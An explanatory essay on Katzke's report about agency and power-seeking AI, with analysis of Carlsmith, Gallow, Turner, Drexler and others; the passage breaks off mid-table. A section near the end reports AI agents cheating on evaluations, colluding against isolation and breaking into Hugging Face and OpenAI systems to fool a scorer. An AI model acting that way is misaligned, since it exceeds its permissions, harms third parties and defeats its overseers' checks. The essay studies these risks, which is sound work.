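# The role of agency in AI existential risk: Corin Katzke's 2024 report for Convergence Analysis

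## The report's question and its account of agency

In April 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), published *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a report by Corin Katzke. In philosophy, an agent is a system that acts on its own beliefs and aims. A person planning a holiday is an agent, unlike a falling rock. Katzke asks what makes a system an agent, what about agency might lead an AI system to seek power, and whether advanced AI will be the kind of agent that does so. Seeking power here means trying to gain or keep power over people and resources in ways the system's designers did not intend.

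The report concerns the risk that transformative AI (TAI) causes an existential catastrophe. TAI is AI whose effect on society rivals that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Katzke wrote the report for a programme called AI Clarity. Convergence Analysis describes the programme's method as scenario planning, in which researchers lay out several plausible futures and check how a strategy would fare in each, instead of relying on one prediction. This approach reflects a distrust of forecasts, for which Katzke (2024) had collected the evidence two months earlier in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*. AI experts give widely different answers in surveys, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, predictions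 about AI progress narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis, though an earlier analysis of other questions was more favourable. The Forecasting Research Institute had experts and people with strong forecasting records argue for months about existential risks, and the two groups still disagreed about AI afterwards. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but there are no past transitions to transformative AI to count.

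In the same post, Katzke borrows the term "strategic parameter" from Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* for an uncertain feature of the world that bears heavily on what to do about AI. Examples include the time left until TAI and the difficulty of making AI safe. Scenario planners create a scenario by giving each parameter a particular value. Agency is also a parameter, but it is harder to define than a date. Two people who disagree about whether TAI will be "agentic" may not mean the same thing by the word, so a large part of the report is philosophy.

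Katzke sorts the existential risks from AI into four kinds. Intentional risk comes from people who use AI maliciously. Structural risk comes from the situation AI's builders are in, such as an arms race. Accidental risk comes from the unforeseen behaviour of complicated systems. Agentic risk, the report's subject, arises when an AI system's goals differ from those of its operators. Katzke claims that agentic threat models, which describe paths to catastrophe that run through an AI agent, are the clearest cases of an existential outcome and perhaps the hardest to avoid. A huge cyberattack or a market crash set off by software would be terrible, but it is hard to see either ending humanity's control of its future. Katzke does not argue that a catastrophe needs an agent, and says that misuse and other threats would dominate if transformative AI turned out not to be agentic.

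In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already explained why agents should be different. He observed that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to stay where it is. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its present power allows, and it will not resist when people step in, whereas a clever agent with the wrong goals might.

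### Six premises become two

Katzke takes Carlsmith's report as the standard statement of the agentic threat. That report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They plan agentically, meaning they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning those models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith argues in six steps and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold.

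| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | What Katzke does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Merges it with premise 2 into "TAI will be agentic" |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Merges it with premise 1 |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Turns it into "agentic TAI will seek power" |
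| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, at a cost of over $1 trillion | 65% | Assumes the large impact, once TAI seeks power |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power | 40% | Assumes it |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Assumes it |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on them. Using low and high guesses for each premise gave totals of roughly 0.1% and 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. A version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) also came to about 5%, but by then Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the original six. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that didn't include a new figure for each premise. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from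 power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith repeated "greater than 10%", this time as the chance of living to see such a catastrophe. On moving from the funder Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith reported in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) being substantially more worried about existential risk from misaligned AI than the typical person there.

Katzke's shorter argument is that TAI will be agentic and that agentic TAI will seek power. It relies on some strong assumptions. Carlsmith required only superhuman skill at some tasks that bring power, while Katzke assumes superhuman skill at all important tasks in order to study agency separately from capability. On this view, such a system would get whatever power it sought, so premises 4 to 6 need no further defence.

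Katzke admits that the assumption is not innocuous. By Carlsmith's estimates, it raises the total probability about fourfold, from 5% to about 21%, because it grants premises 4, 5 and 6, which together come to about 25%. The comparison is rough, since Carlsmith was rating weaker systems than the ones Katzke has in mind, but it shows which doubts the assumption removes. Carlsmith gave premise 4 only 65% partly because smaller failures would probably come first and warn people. He put premise 5 at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the defeat of everyone. Such warnings and recoveries don't figure in an argument that starts with an AI already better than us at everything.

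Dropping premise 6 matters less. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so he has to argue that losing power to AI would destroy that potential. If permanent loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe, that argument is unnecessary.

The other assumption is that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy would be strategically aware. Katzke reasons that such a system must be able to model power accurately. That seems right, but Carlsmith's condition for strategic awareness also requires the system to use those models in making its own plans. Carlsmith notes that systems like GPT-3, an early large language model, might know a great deal about how the world works without using any of it to plan. A system with superhuman skill at answering questions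 about strategy would have the knowledge, but whether it would also use that knowledge for its own goals is close to the question Katzke set out to answer.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Carlsmith warned that unclear concepts like "agent" were among the most likely reasons the whole argument could mislead. Katzke responds by drawing on the philosophy of action, which studies what people do on purpose. According to the field's standard causal theory, an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way.

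Donald Davidson gave the best-known version in his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. For Davidson, the right mental states are a desire and a belief. In Katzke's example, I want a soda and believe that a machine will give me one if I put money in, and together this desire and belief cause me to put money in. They also explain the act and give me a reason for it. They would not explain my setting fire to the machine, which would require some other desire and belief.

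Most philosophers of action now think that an account of agency based only on beliefs and desires is incomplete, and Katzke agrees. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a distinct kind of state that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. I can want a soda all afternoon and rationally never get one, perhaps because I am avoiding sugar. But if I *intend* to get one, do not reconsider, and still do nothing, something has gone wrong with me as an agent. Intentions also have what Bratman calls inertia, which means that they persist until there is a reason to reconsider them. They also lead to further intentions, such as to find a machine and to bring a wallet. Bratman describes plans as "intentions writ large". Many animals may have simple intentions without being able to build them into plans.

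Katzke matches this to Carlsmith's definition, with desires corresponding to objectives, beliefs to models of the world, and intentions to plans. An AI system could therefore model the world and rank outcomes but still lack agency because it can't form intentions.

Katzke does not apply this requirement very strictly. A chess program that works out its best line afresh before every move has a model of the board and prefers some positions to others, but it carries no commitment from one move to the next, so it lacks inertia in Bratman's sense. Katzke still counts a chess-playing system as an agent "in a minimal sense". Either the program has intentions in some very thin sense or minimal agents don't need them, and Katzke does not say which. Bratman's addition matters more for systems that pursue a goal over weeks, because much of what would make them effective and hard to stop is their tendency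 to stick to a plan and fill in its missing steps.

Under the standard theory, too many events count as actions, a well-known flaw that philosophers call the problem of deviant causal chains. Suppose a guest at a party wants to distract the others, believes that dropping a glass of wine would do it, and intends to drop one. The thought makes the guest so nervous that the glass slips. The guest's belief, desire and intention caused the glass to fall, but the guest did not drop it on purpose. Philosophers have proposed many accounts of what it means for such mental states to cause an event "in the right way", but none so far has ruled out every case like this.

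Katzke sets the problem aside for a reason taken from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether bodies such as companies can be agents, they prefer the theory that best helps people predict and intervene over the one that gets every case right. Katzke adds that, for AI safety, it is better to count too many systems as agents than to miss one. This is a sensible policy for screening systems, and actions caused by nervousness are not a practical concern with AI. But it is a drawback in an argument that begins "TAI will be agentic", because the easier it is to count as an agent, the easier that claim is to satisfy and the less anyone can infer from it about danger.

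### Looking inside, or watching what it does

Davidson, Bratman and (as Katzke reads the 2021 report) Carlsmith all hold that a system is an agent because it has internal states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions. Katzke calls this view realism about agency. If realism is true, an inspector could in principle recognise an agent by finding those states inside it, before it had done anything.

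In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes a way to predict what a thing will do: treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do, given what it believes and wants. He calls this the intentional strategy, and he calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by means of it an intentional system. The strategy must help us predict something we couldn't already predict. Saying that a lectern desires to stay where it is doesn't help, because we already knew it would stay there. On Dennett's view, we first discover that the strategy works for some object, and only then look inside it for parts to call representations. Katzke calls this position instrumentalism.

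Carlsmith is harder to classify than Katzke suggests. Katzke finds instrumentalist language in the later report *Scheming AIs* (2023), where Carlsmith asks whether treating certain AIs as pursuing goals will predict their behavior well. But Carlsmith had already said in 2021 that a system need not use any particular algorithm or form of representation, as long as it does something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions.

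The dispute matters in practice because it affects what developers can do in advance. They can do little except watch if agency shows only in behaviour, but if it depends on inner structure, they can try to build systems without that structure or design safer agents. Engineers do design agents, so Katzke rejects a strong form of instrumentalism under which nobody could tell beforehand whether a system will be an agent. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, the reward function plays something like the role of desire, and anyone can read it before deployment.

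The part about design persuasively shows that people can foresee agency, but it does not show that agency consists in inner states. An instrumentalist can also expect the next chess program to play to win, because the last ten did. The reward function is a weaker example because it is a signal used in training, and the finished system need not contain anything that matches it. Carlsmith says that in current machine learning, developers search for systems that do well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding those systems' objectives.

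Katzke has more sympathy for a weaker claim, that nobody can establish in advance that a system *won't* be an agent. Organisms, firms and computers are built very differently, but people learned to predict the behaviour of nearly all of them before they could interpret their internal workings. Agentic behaviour in advanced AI may therefore appear before anyone understands what produces it. Later findings fit this fairly well. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), a paper about agents that run on large language models, cites work in which AI systems protected their goals from change, performed below their ability, and went to extreme lengths to resist shutdown. It uses these behavioural findings, along with the difficulty of detecting misalignment, to argue for controlling how much agency new systems have. Under the weaker claim, developers can still design against agency and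 look for signs of it, but they cannot certify a system as a non-agent by inspection alone.

### Two ways of being more or less of an agent

To be useful for understanding AI existential risk, a theory of agency must account for how agents differ. A dog is an agent, for example, but Katzke writes, "I assume my dog does not intend to take over the world." Katzke distinguishes agents along two dimensions, rationality and representational complexity.

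An agent is rational to the degree that it meets certain standards, which List and Pettit sort into three groups. Attitude-to-fact standards require its beliefs to be true. Attitude-to-attitude standards require its states to fit one another. The agent should avoid contradictions and accept what follows from its beliefs, and Bratman adds that its plans should be able to succeed together and include the steps they need. Attitude-to-action standards require it to do what its beliefs, desires and intentions support. An agent can meet some of these standards while failing others. Suppose someone has better reason to take the train, firmly intends to drive, and then absent-mindedly boards the train. Katzke would call this person externally rational, because taking the train was sensible, and internally irrational, because they didn't follow through on their intention.

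Katzke adds a fourth standard, fact-to-attitude, which measures how closely the world comes to match what the agent wants. This would be an odd measure of a single agent's rationality, because an agent can do well on it through wealth or luck, such as winning the lottery, without being more rational. Katzke's better suggestion is to use it to judge the other standards. On this view, consistency and true beliefs count as rational because they tend to help agents get what they want. That raises the question of which agents and wants should count, which comes up again in the argument about power.

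Representational complexity is how rich an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are. Katzke includes it because rationality alone would make a thermostat more of an agent than a human being. If the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is set to 20, the thermostat has one belief, that the room is at 18, and the belief is true. It has one desire, for the room to be at 20, and no other desire to conflict with it. It turns on the heating, as the belief and desire require, and the room soon reaches 20. The thermostat therefore meets all four standards of rationality. A human being does far worse, with a great many beliefs, some false and some contradictory, and plans that are never carried out.

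A thermostat lacks complexity. It represents the world as a single number and can do only two things. Treating it as an agent also adds nothing to treating it as a device. When the room overheats, the mechanical view suggests a loose wire, while the intentional view suggests that the thermostat has changed its mind about the temperature, which doesn't help find the fault. Dennett holds that there is "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a creature with a real inner picture of the world, only increasingly demanding representations. List and Pettit add that as these representations grow richer, it becomes harder to explain what an agent does without treating it as one, even though it has more ways to fail and therefore tends to be less rational.

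Carlsmith excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill because they do nothing close enough to planning with a model of the world. He includes MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves. For the threat argument, Carlsmith's distinction is the more useful of the two. If a thermostat is a small agent, "TAI will be agentic" is true almost regardless of what people build, and the claim is informative only once someone specifies how much rationality and complexity a system needs to be dangerous. Katzke concedes that the two-claim model is too simple because agency and power-seeking both come in degrees, but gives no threshold for either.

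A more recent working paper, Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated in July 2026), uses a larger set of measures. Chai and Railton doubt that one scale can rank the higher levels of agency, so they give each system a profile across seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, expecting outcomes, choosing between actions, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six more or less without outside control. A single nerve cell and a light switch that responds to movement are near the bottom, because each has a fixed reaction to a stimulus. A sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room are a little higher. The larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on the reef to settle, but it cannot plan.

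Chai and Railton do not discuss the ordinary thermostat, but it would rank low, alongside the light switch, because it has no expectations and does not learn, however faultlessly it runs. Some of Katzke's scheme overlaps with their seven capacities. Representational complexity is close to the first, and Bratman's intentions belong with planning. Their list has no overall measure of how well an agent's behavior fits its own beliefs and aims, which would be the most useful thing to know in predicting whether it will follow an argument for seizing power to its conclusion. Katzke's scheme, in turn, has nothing that corresponds to autonomy. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the end goals of today's AI agents, while the systems work out the sub-goals and plans. A system could score very high on both of Katzke's dimensions while still working on a task that a person gave it.

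## Whether AI agents would seek power

A system can meet every condition in Katzke's account of agency and still not seek power. The usual reason to expect that it would is that power helps with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and it has more computers. Carlsmith adds power itself to the list, and Katzke sees most of Bostrom's five goals as ways of getting power.

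In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement. The Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis is that *having* power, resources and the like would probably be useful to the agent. The Instrumental Convergence Thesis is that it would probably be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. Gallow denies that it is rational to pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he might well fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

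Katzke adopts the distinction but explains the gap differently, arguing that an ideally rational agent pursues whatever is useful to it, so the two theses differ only for agents that are less than ideally rational. The billionaire example shows why this is wrong. A person can rationally decline to chase a fortune, and an ideally rational agent might decline to seek power for the same sort of reason.

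Whether power is useful to an agent also depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to achieve your ends with no downside, then it is useful by definition, but Gallow points out that so are birthday candles with no downside. Katzke prefers to define power roughly as having more options, as a queen has more moves than a bishop in chess. This definition makes the claim that power is useful more informative but less certain, since extra options take time to consider and other people may resent you for having them.

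### If an AI's goals were random

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit. He grants Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat the desires of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, as a random draw from all possible desires.

In the model, a "world" is a way things might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a score. Gallow draws these scores so that every world has the same expected score, scores are as likely to fall above the average as below it, and each score is independent of the others. Sia rates an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of each world's score multiplied by the probability that the act leads to that world. Each world includes what Sia did to get there, so two acts never lead to the same world. Sia could therefore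 prefer continuing to calculate pi over stopping to dismantle humanity.

For any two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, though, some can be likelier than others to come out on top. Suppose all the scores come from one normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has a standard deviation of σ√(p₁² + p₂² + …). An act with one certain outcome keeps the full spread, while an act with several possible outcomes averages their scores, which pulls its expected utility towards the middle. Here is how that works out for three acts:

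| Act | Equally likely worlds it may lead to | Spread of its expected utility | Chance that it is Sia's best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | σ | 37.5% |
| B | 2 | 0.71σ | 32.4% |
| C | 3 | 0.58σ | 30.1% |

Act A has the most extreme score, so it is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. Gallow concludes that Sia would lean towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias is mild and does not obviously favour the goals on Bostrom's list. Making yourself smarter, for example, leaves a lot to chance, because you can't predict what you will decide afterwards.

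Gallow also proves that, with n acts available, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. So in a three-way choice, no act, including seizing power, can be more than 50% likely.

He finds two further biases when Sia makes a series of decisions, one of which is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two outcomes instead of a single fixed one. If the scores for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

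The other bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices like this. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, while a "sophisticated" agent predicts what its later self will want and chooses accordingly. Gallow finds the bias in both, though for different reasons and perhaps not to the same degree.

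Gallow gives an example of how wanting more choices differs from wanting power or survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. All else equal, a resolute Sia is much more likely to play roulette, because more of the available plans begin that way.

Gallow does not think this establishes Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. Even if an agent with random desires were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination could still be unlikely. Similarly, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

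We shouldn't take the percentages in the table too seriously, because they depend on how finely we divide up the worlds. Suppose we split act A's single world into a hundred equally likely versions that differ only in the position of a grain of sand. The model draws a separate desire for each version, so A's spread falls to a tenth of σ and A becomes the *least* likely act to be best, even though no sensible agent would care about the grain of sand. Gallow's negative result seems more robust: if all we know about an agent is that its goals are random, we can't infer that it will seek power.

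### Goals that come from people

Katzke replies that an AI's goals won't be random. Designers will try to build agents with human-like goals, and if the agents learn from data that people produced, that data will heavily over-represent human goals. Money and status help with many human goals. Power might therefore be useful for most of the goals an AI is likely to have, even if it is only slightly favoured across all possible goals.

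Gallow assumed random goals as a concession to Bostrom, and he thinks dropping the assumption may make AI look safer. If we train Sia for a particular task, she is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things she could want. Whether that makes her seek power depends on the task.

Katzke says that none of Gallow's examples of goals that don't call for seeking power is typical of humans. That is fair for the agents that only want to die or to press a button. But Gallow's other example is an agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would only delay it. Fetching milk is a very ordinary human goal, and people will want AI to run a lot of errands.

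Katzke's point that even an errand is hard to specify is stronger. If Sia is told to deliver the milk within as few ticks of your watch as possible, she might start by destroying the watch. Training can also instil a goal that is close to the intended task but differs from it. Still, destroying a watch is far less extreme than seeking world domination, and the argument from human goals looks stronger for open-ended assignments, such as making a company grow, than for errands.

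Katzke also suggests that if reason can discover moral truths, a superintelligent agent might be drawn to them, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore requires that no such truths exist. Bostrom had explicitly denied that the thesis requires this. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent could have all of that without the ability to grasp moral facts.

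### Superhuman skill in a messy agent

An agent might not seize power even if doing so would be rational. Katzke draws on Carlsmith's contrast between clean and messy agency. A clean agent has a goal and a separate planner that works out how to achieve it. A messy agent has a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell which desires are final goals and which are means. People are messy agents. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may still want dessert after noticing that it doesn't serve their health.

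A messy agent could have heuristics that make it superhuman across a familiar range of options, yet never consider seizing power because that option lies outside the range. For example, a chess program might win more often if it manipulated its human opponent, but it has no model of human psychology or of anything else beyond the board.

This is a real possibility for many AI systems, but it fits badly with Katzke's assumption that TAI is superhuman at *all* important tasks, including political and military strategy. Such a system would be familiar with the option of gaining power. Messiness can even make things worse. A messy agent might come to want resources or control for their own sake, as people want sugar, even where they serve none of its other goals. It might also make itself more rational if that would help it get what it wants.

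### How much power, and at what cost

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument for catastrophe needs more than either of Gallow's theses. His "Goal Realization" is the claim that things like power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect a takeover, we need a reason to think an AI would lack such scruples or have them too weakly to matter.

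Several researchers have tried to provide that reason mathematically. The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards. A state gives the agent more power if the agent can expect to collect higher rewards afterwards, averaged over the different rewards it might care about. Being switched off is a state the agent can never leave.

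Suppose an agent can either be switched off or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. In three quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, the highest reward is in the room. An agent patient enough to care mainly about where it settles will therefore avoid being switched off under most assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

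Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to take over would resist being switched off, but so might an agent that wants to save the whales. He also doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent by counting the ways its values could be shuffled among outcomes. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, the fact that those numbers could be swapped doesn't show that he is likely to rob her, because his upbringing made the swapped values very unlikely.

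His cleverest objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The second is surely right, and the grain of sand example raised the same problem for Gallow's percentages.

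These objections are convincing against the theorem, but they leave open what a particular AI with particular goals would do. Carlsmith, who wrote in 2025 that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", gives a more useful set of conditions:

- **Agency.** The AI can make plans, its plans actually drive its behaviour, it sticks to them, and it considers plans that involve "going rogue", meaning seeking power in ways nobody intended.
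- **Motivation.** It cares about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Going rogue looks better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run if she did. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job. If the money is worth 10 to her, lying and stealing −3, getting caught −8, and her job 1, then theft is worth half of 7 minus half of 8, or −0.5. That is less than her job is worth, so she doesn't steal. If she were certain to succeed, theft would be worth 7 and she would steal, even though her desires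 were the same.

This explains why the classic argument seemed so strong. The AI in that argument could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and it can probably find a way to take over that doesn't violate its moral constraints. Carlsmith says the argument then requires only a weak form of instrumental convergence, in which the AI prefers having taken over to its best alternative. Bostrom was also thinking mainly of an agent without serious rivals, and he acknowledged that an agent with strong competitors or poor technology might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources.

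Katzke assumes that a superhuman system would get whatever power it sought. The argument is strongest in this easy case, but even here its conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires.

Carlsmith expects developers to build AI that meets the agency and motivation conditions, or comes close, because an AI largely needs to meet them to be a good employee. He is less sure about incentives. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent could take over easily if AI improves very fast, but he thinks other powerful AIs would probably exist by then and might help restrain it. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a situation in which our safety depends on many AIs choosing not to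 seek power, or on our success in limiting what they can do.

### What AI agents have done so far

Thorstad is fairly optimistic that AI systems will have moral scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it is working on a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in its *June August 2025 progress report* that it had found AI systems cheating in its evaluations even though they were aware that users wouldn't want this.

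A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The article also reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

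METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different account of the motive. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them managed to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Some had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, mentions other reasons in a summary under the same title, including getting hold of shared infrastructure and login credentials.

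This is instrumental behaviour of the kind Bostrom predicted. Nobody told the agents to seek allies, information or access to other people's computers, but they sought all of these in order to pass. Their behaviour also complicates Gallow's point about training. The agents' goal was close to their task, but it was a passing score rather than an honest solution, and this mattered when no honest solution existed. The milk example assumes that the shop is open, but if the straightforward way to do an errand is blocked, even a small goal can make unauthorised power useful.

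The investigation did not find that the agents had a drive for lasting power. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In Carlsmith's terms, they could plan, considered rogue options and had weak inhibitions, but their aims were mostly confined to the test and they showed little sign of caring what happened afterwards. However, the investigators mostly studied a single week and did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

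Simple means-end reasoning doesn't explain some of what they found. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. Cotra agrees that the agents weren't playing "the long game", but she still considers the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and length of planning could lead agents to try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and use it to influence the next, more capable models.

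## Whether advanced AI has to be an agent

The arguments about power-seeking apply only to AI that pursues goals, and some people think that very capable AI needn't do so. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what is now called tool AI, which gives people information or recommendations and leaves the action to them. He used Google Maps as an example in a later essay, quoted at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If you don't like that route, you can change the settings to get another. The program has no goal that depends on which way you drive, so tricking you would serve no purpose.

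As Karnofsky described them, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose to build a tool. IBM's Watson gave its answers as a contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

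A good enough calculation can be dangerous even if the program only displays the result. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources you have. The most powerful of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. Even if the plan doesn't state this aim, it might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead you to consult the tool so often that you end up doing whatever it recommends.

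The essay goes too far in calling the tool "motivated" to bring this about, since Karnofsky's tool has no stake in which plan you pick. But a search that scores plans only by how well they achieve the goal could still rank such a plan first. Gwern adds that the summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, and that users will check less as they come to trust the tool. The safety of tool AI is therefore limited by how well people can tell what a plan would do.

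### Many services instead of one agent

Gallow asks why a superintelligence couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Katzke, who counts even a chess program as a minimal agent, replies that such a system might lack only a desire that spans all those tasks, such as the desire to be a competent assistant. The superintelligence might be a collection of smaller systems, each with its own narrow aim.

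*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea into a model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which superintelligence consists of many services that each do a particular kind of task, including developing new services. Drexler argues that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, limited in scope and duration. One of his examples is translation. A superb translator needs to know a lot about the world, but its job is to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the translation is finished. Money, allies and survival wouldn't help it do that job. CAIS can include agents that do limited tasks. Drexler claims only that superintelligence doesn't require an agent with ambitions for the world at large.

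Translation is a convincing example, but running a company is harder to fit into the model. People can divide the work into limited tasks, such as drafting a budget or finding a supplier, but someone still has to choose the next task and notice when the plan is failing. If a person does that, the company moves at a person's pace, and if another service does it, that service looks a lot like the planner Drexler hoped to avoid. Katzke also points out that CAIS shows only that developers *could* reach transformative AI without dangerous agents. A single agent might be an easier way to automate some valuable tasks, and if being first brings a big advantage, developers may choose it despite the greater risk.

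Drexler also wrote before general-purpose language models became the usual basis for AI products. One model can now translate, write code and make plans. The chess program doesn't plan to manipulate its opponent because it has information only about chess, whereas a general model is limited mostly by the task people give it and the tools they let it use, and people can change both in minutes.

A large collection of services might behave like one agent even if each service is limited. Drexler, however, calls it a mistake to assume that we "can (or should, or even must)" model a system of many AI agents as a single agent. He argues that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of different agents, and that some of them may be competing for a task or criticising each other's proposals.

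Katzke argues that Drexler is right that we don't always *have* to treat a group as an agent, but wrong if he means that we never *can*. We predict what states and companies will do by treating them as agents, even though political parties fight each other and departments compete for budgets. List and Pettit, whose book on group agency Katzke draws on, even see the difficulty of adding up members' preferences as a point in favour of group agents. They think a group is an agent in its own right to the extent that its attitudes can't easily be reduced to those of its members.

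A voting puzzle, well known in this field, shows how that can happen. Suppose three AI systems decide whether to release a drug, and the rule is to release it only if it both works and is safe:

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System 2 | Yes | No | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | No |
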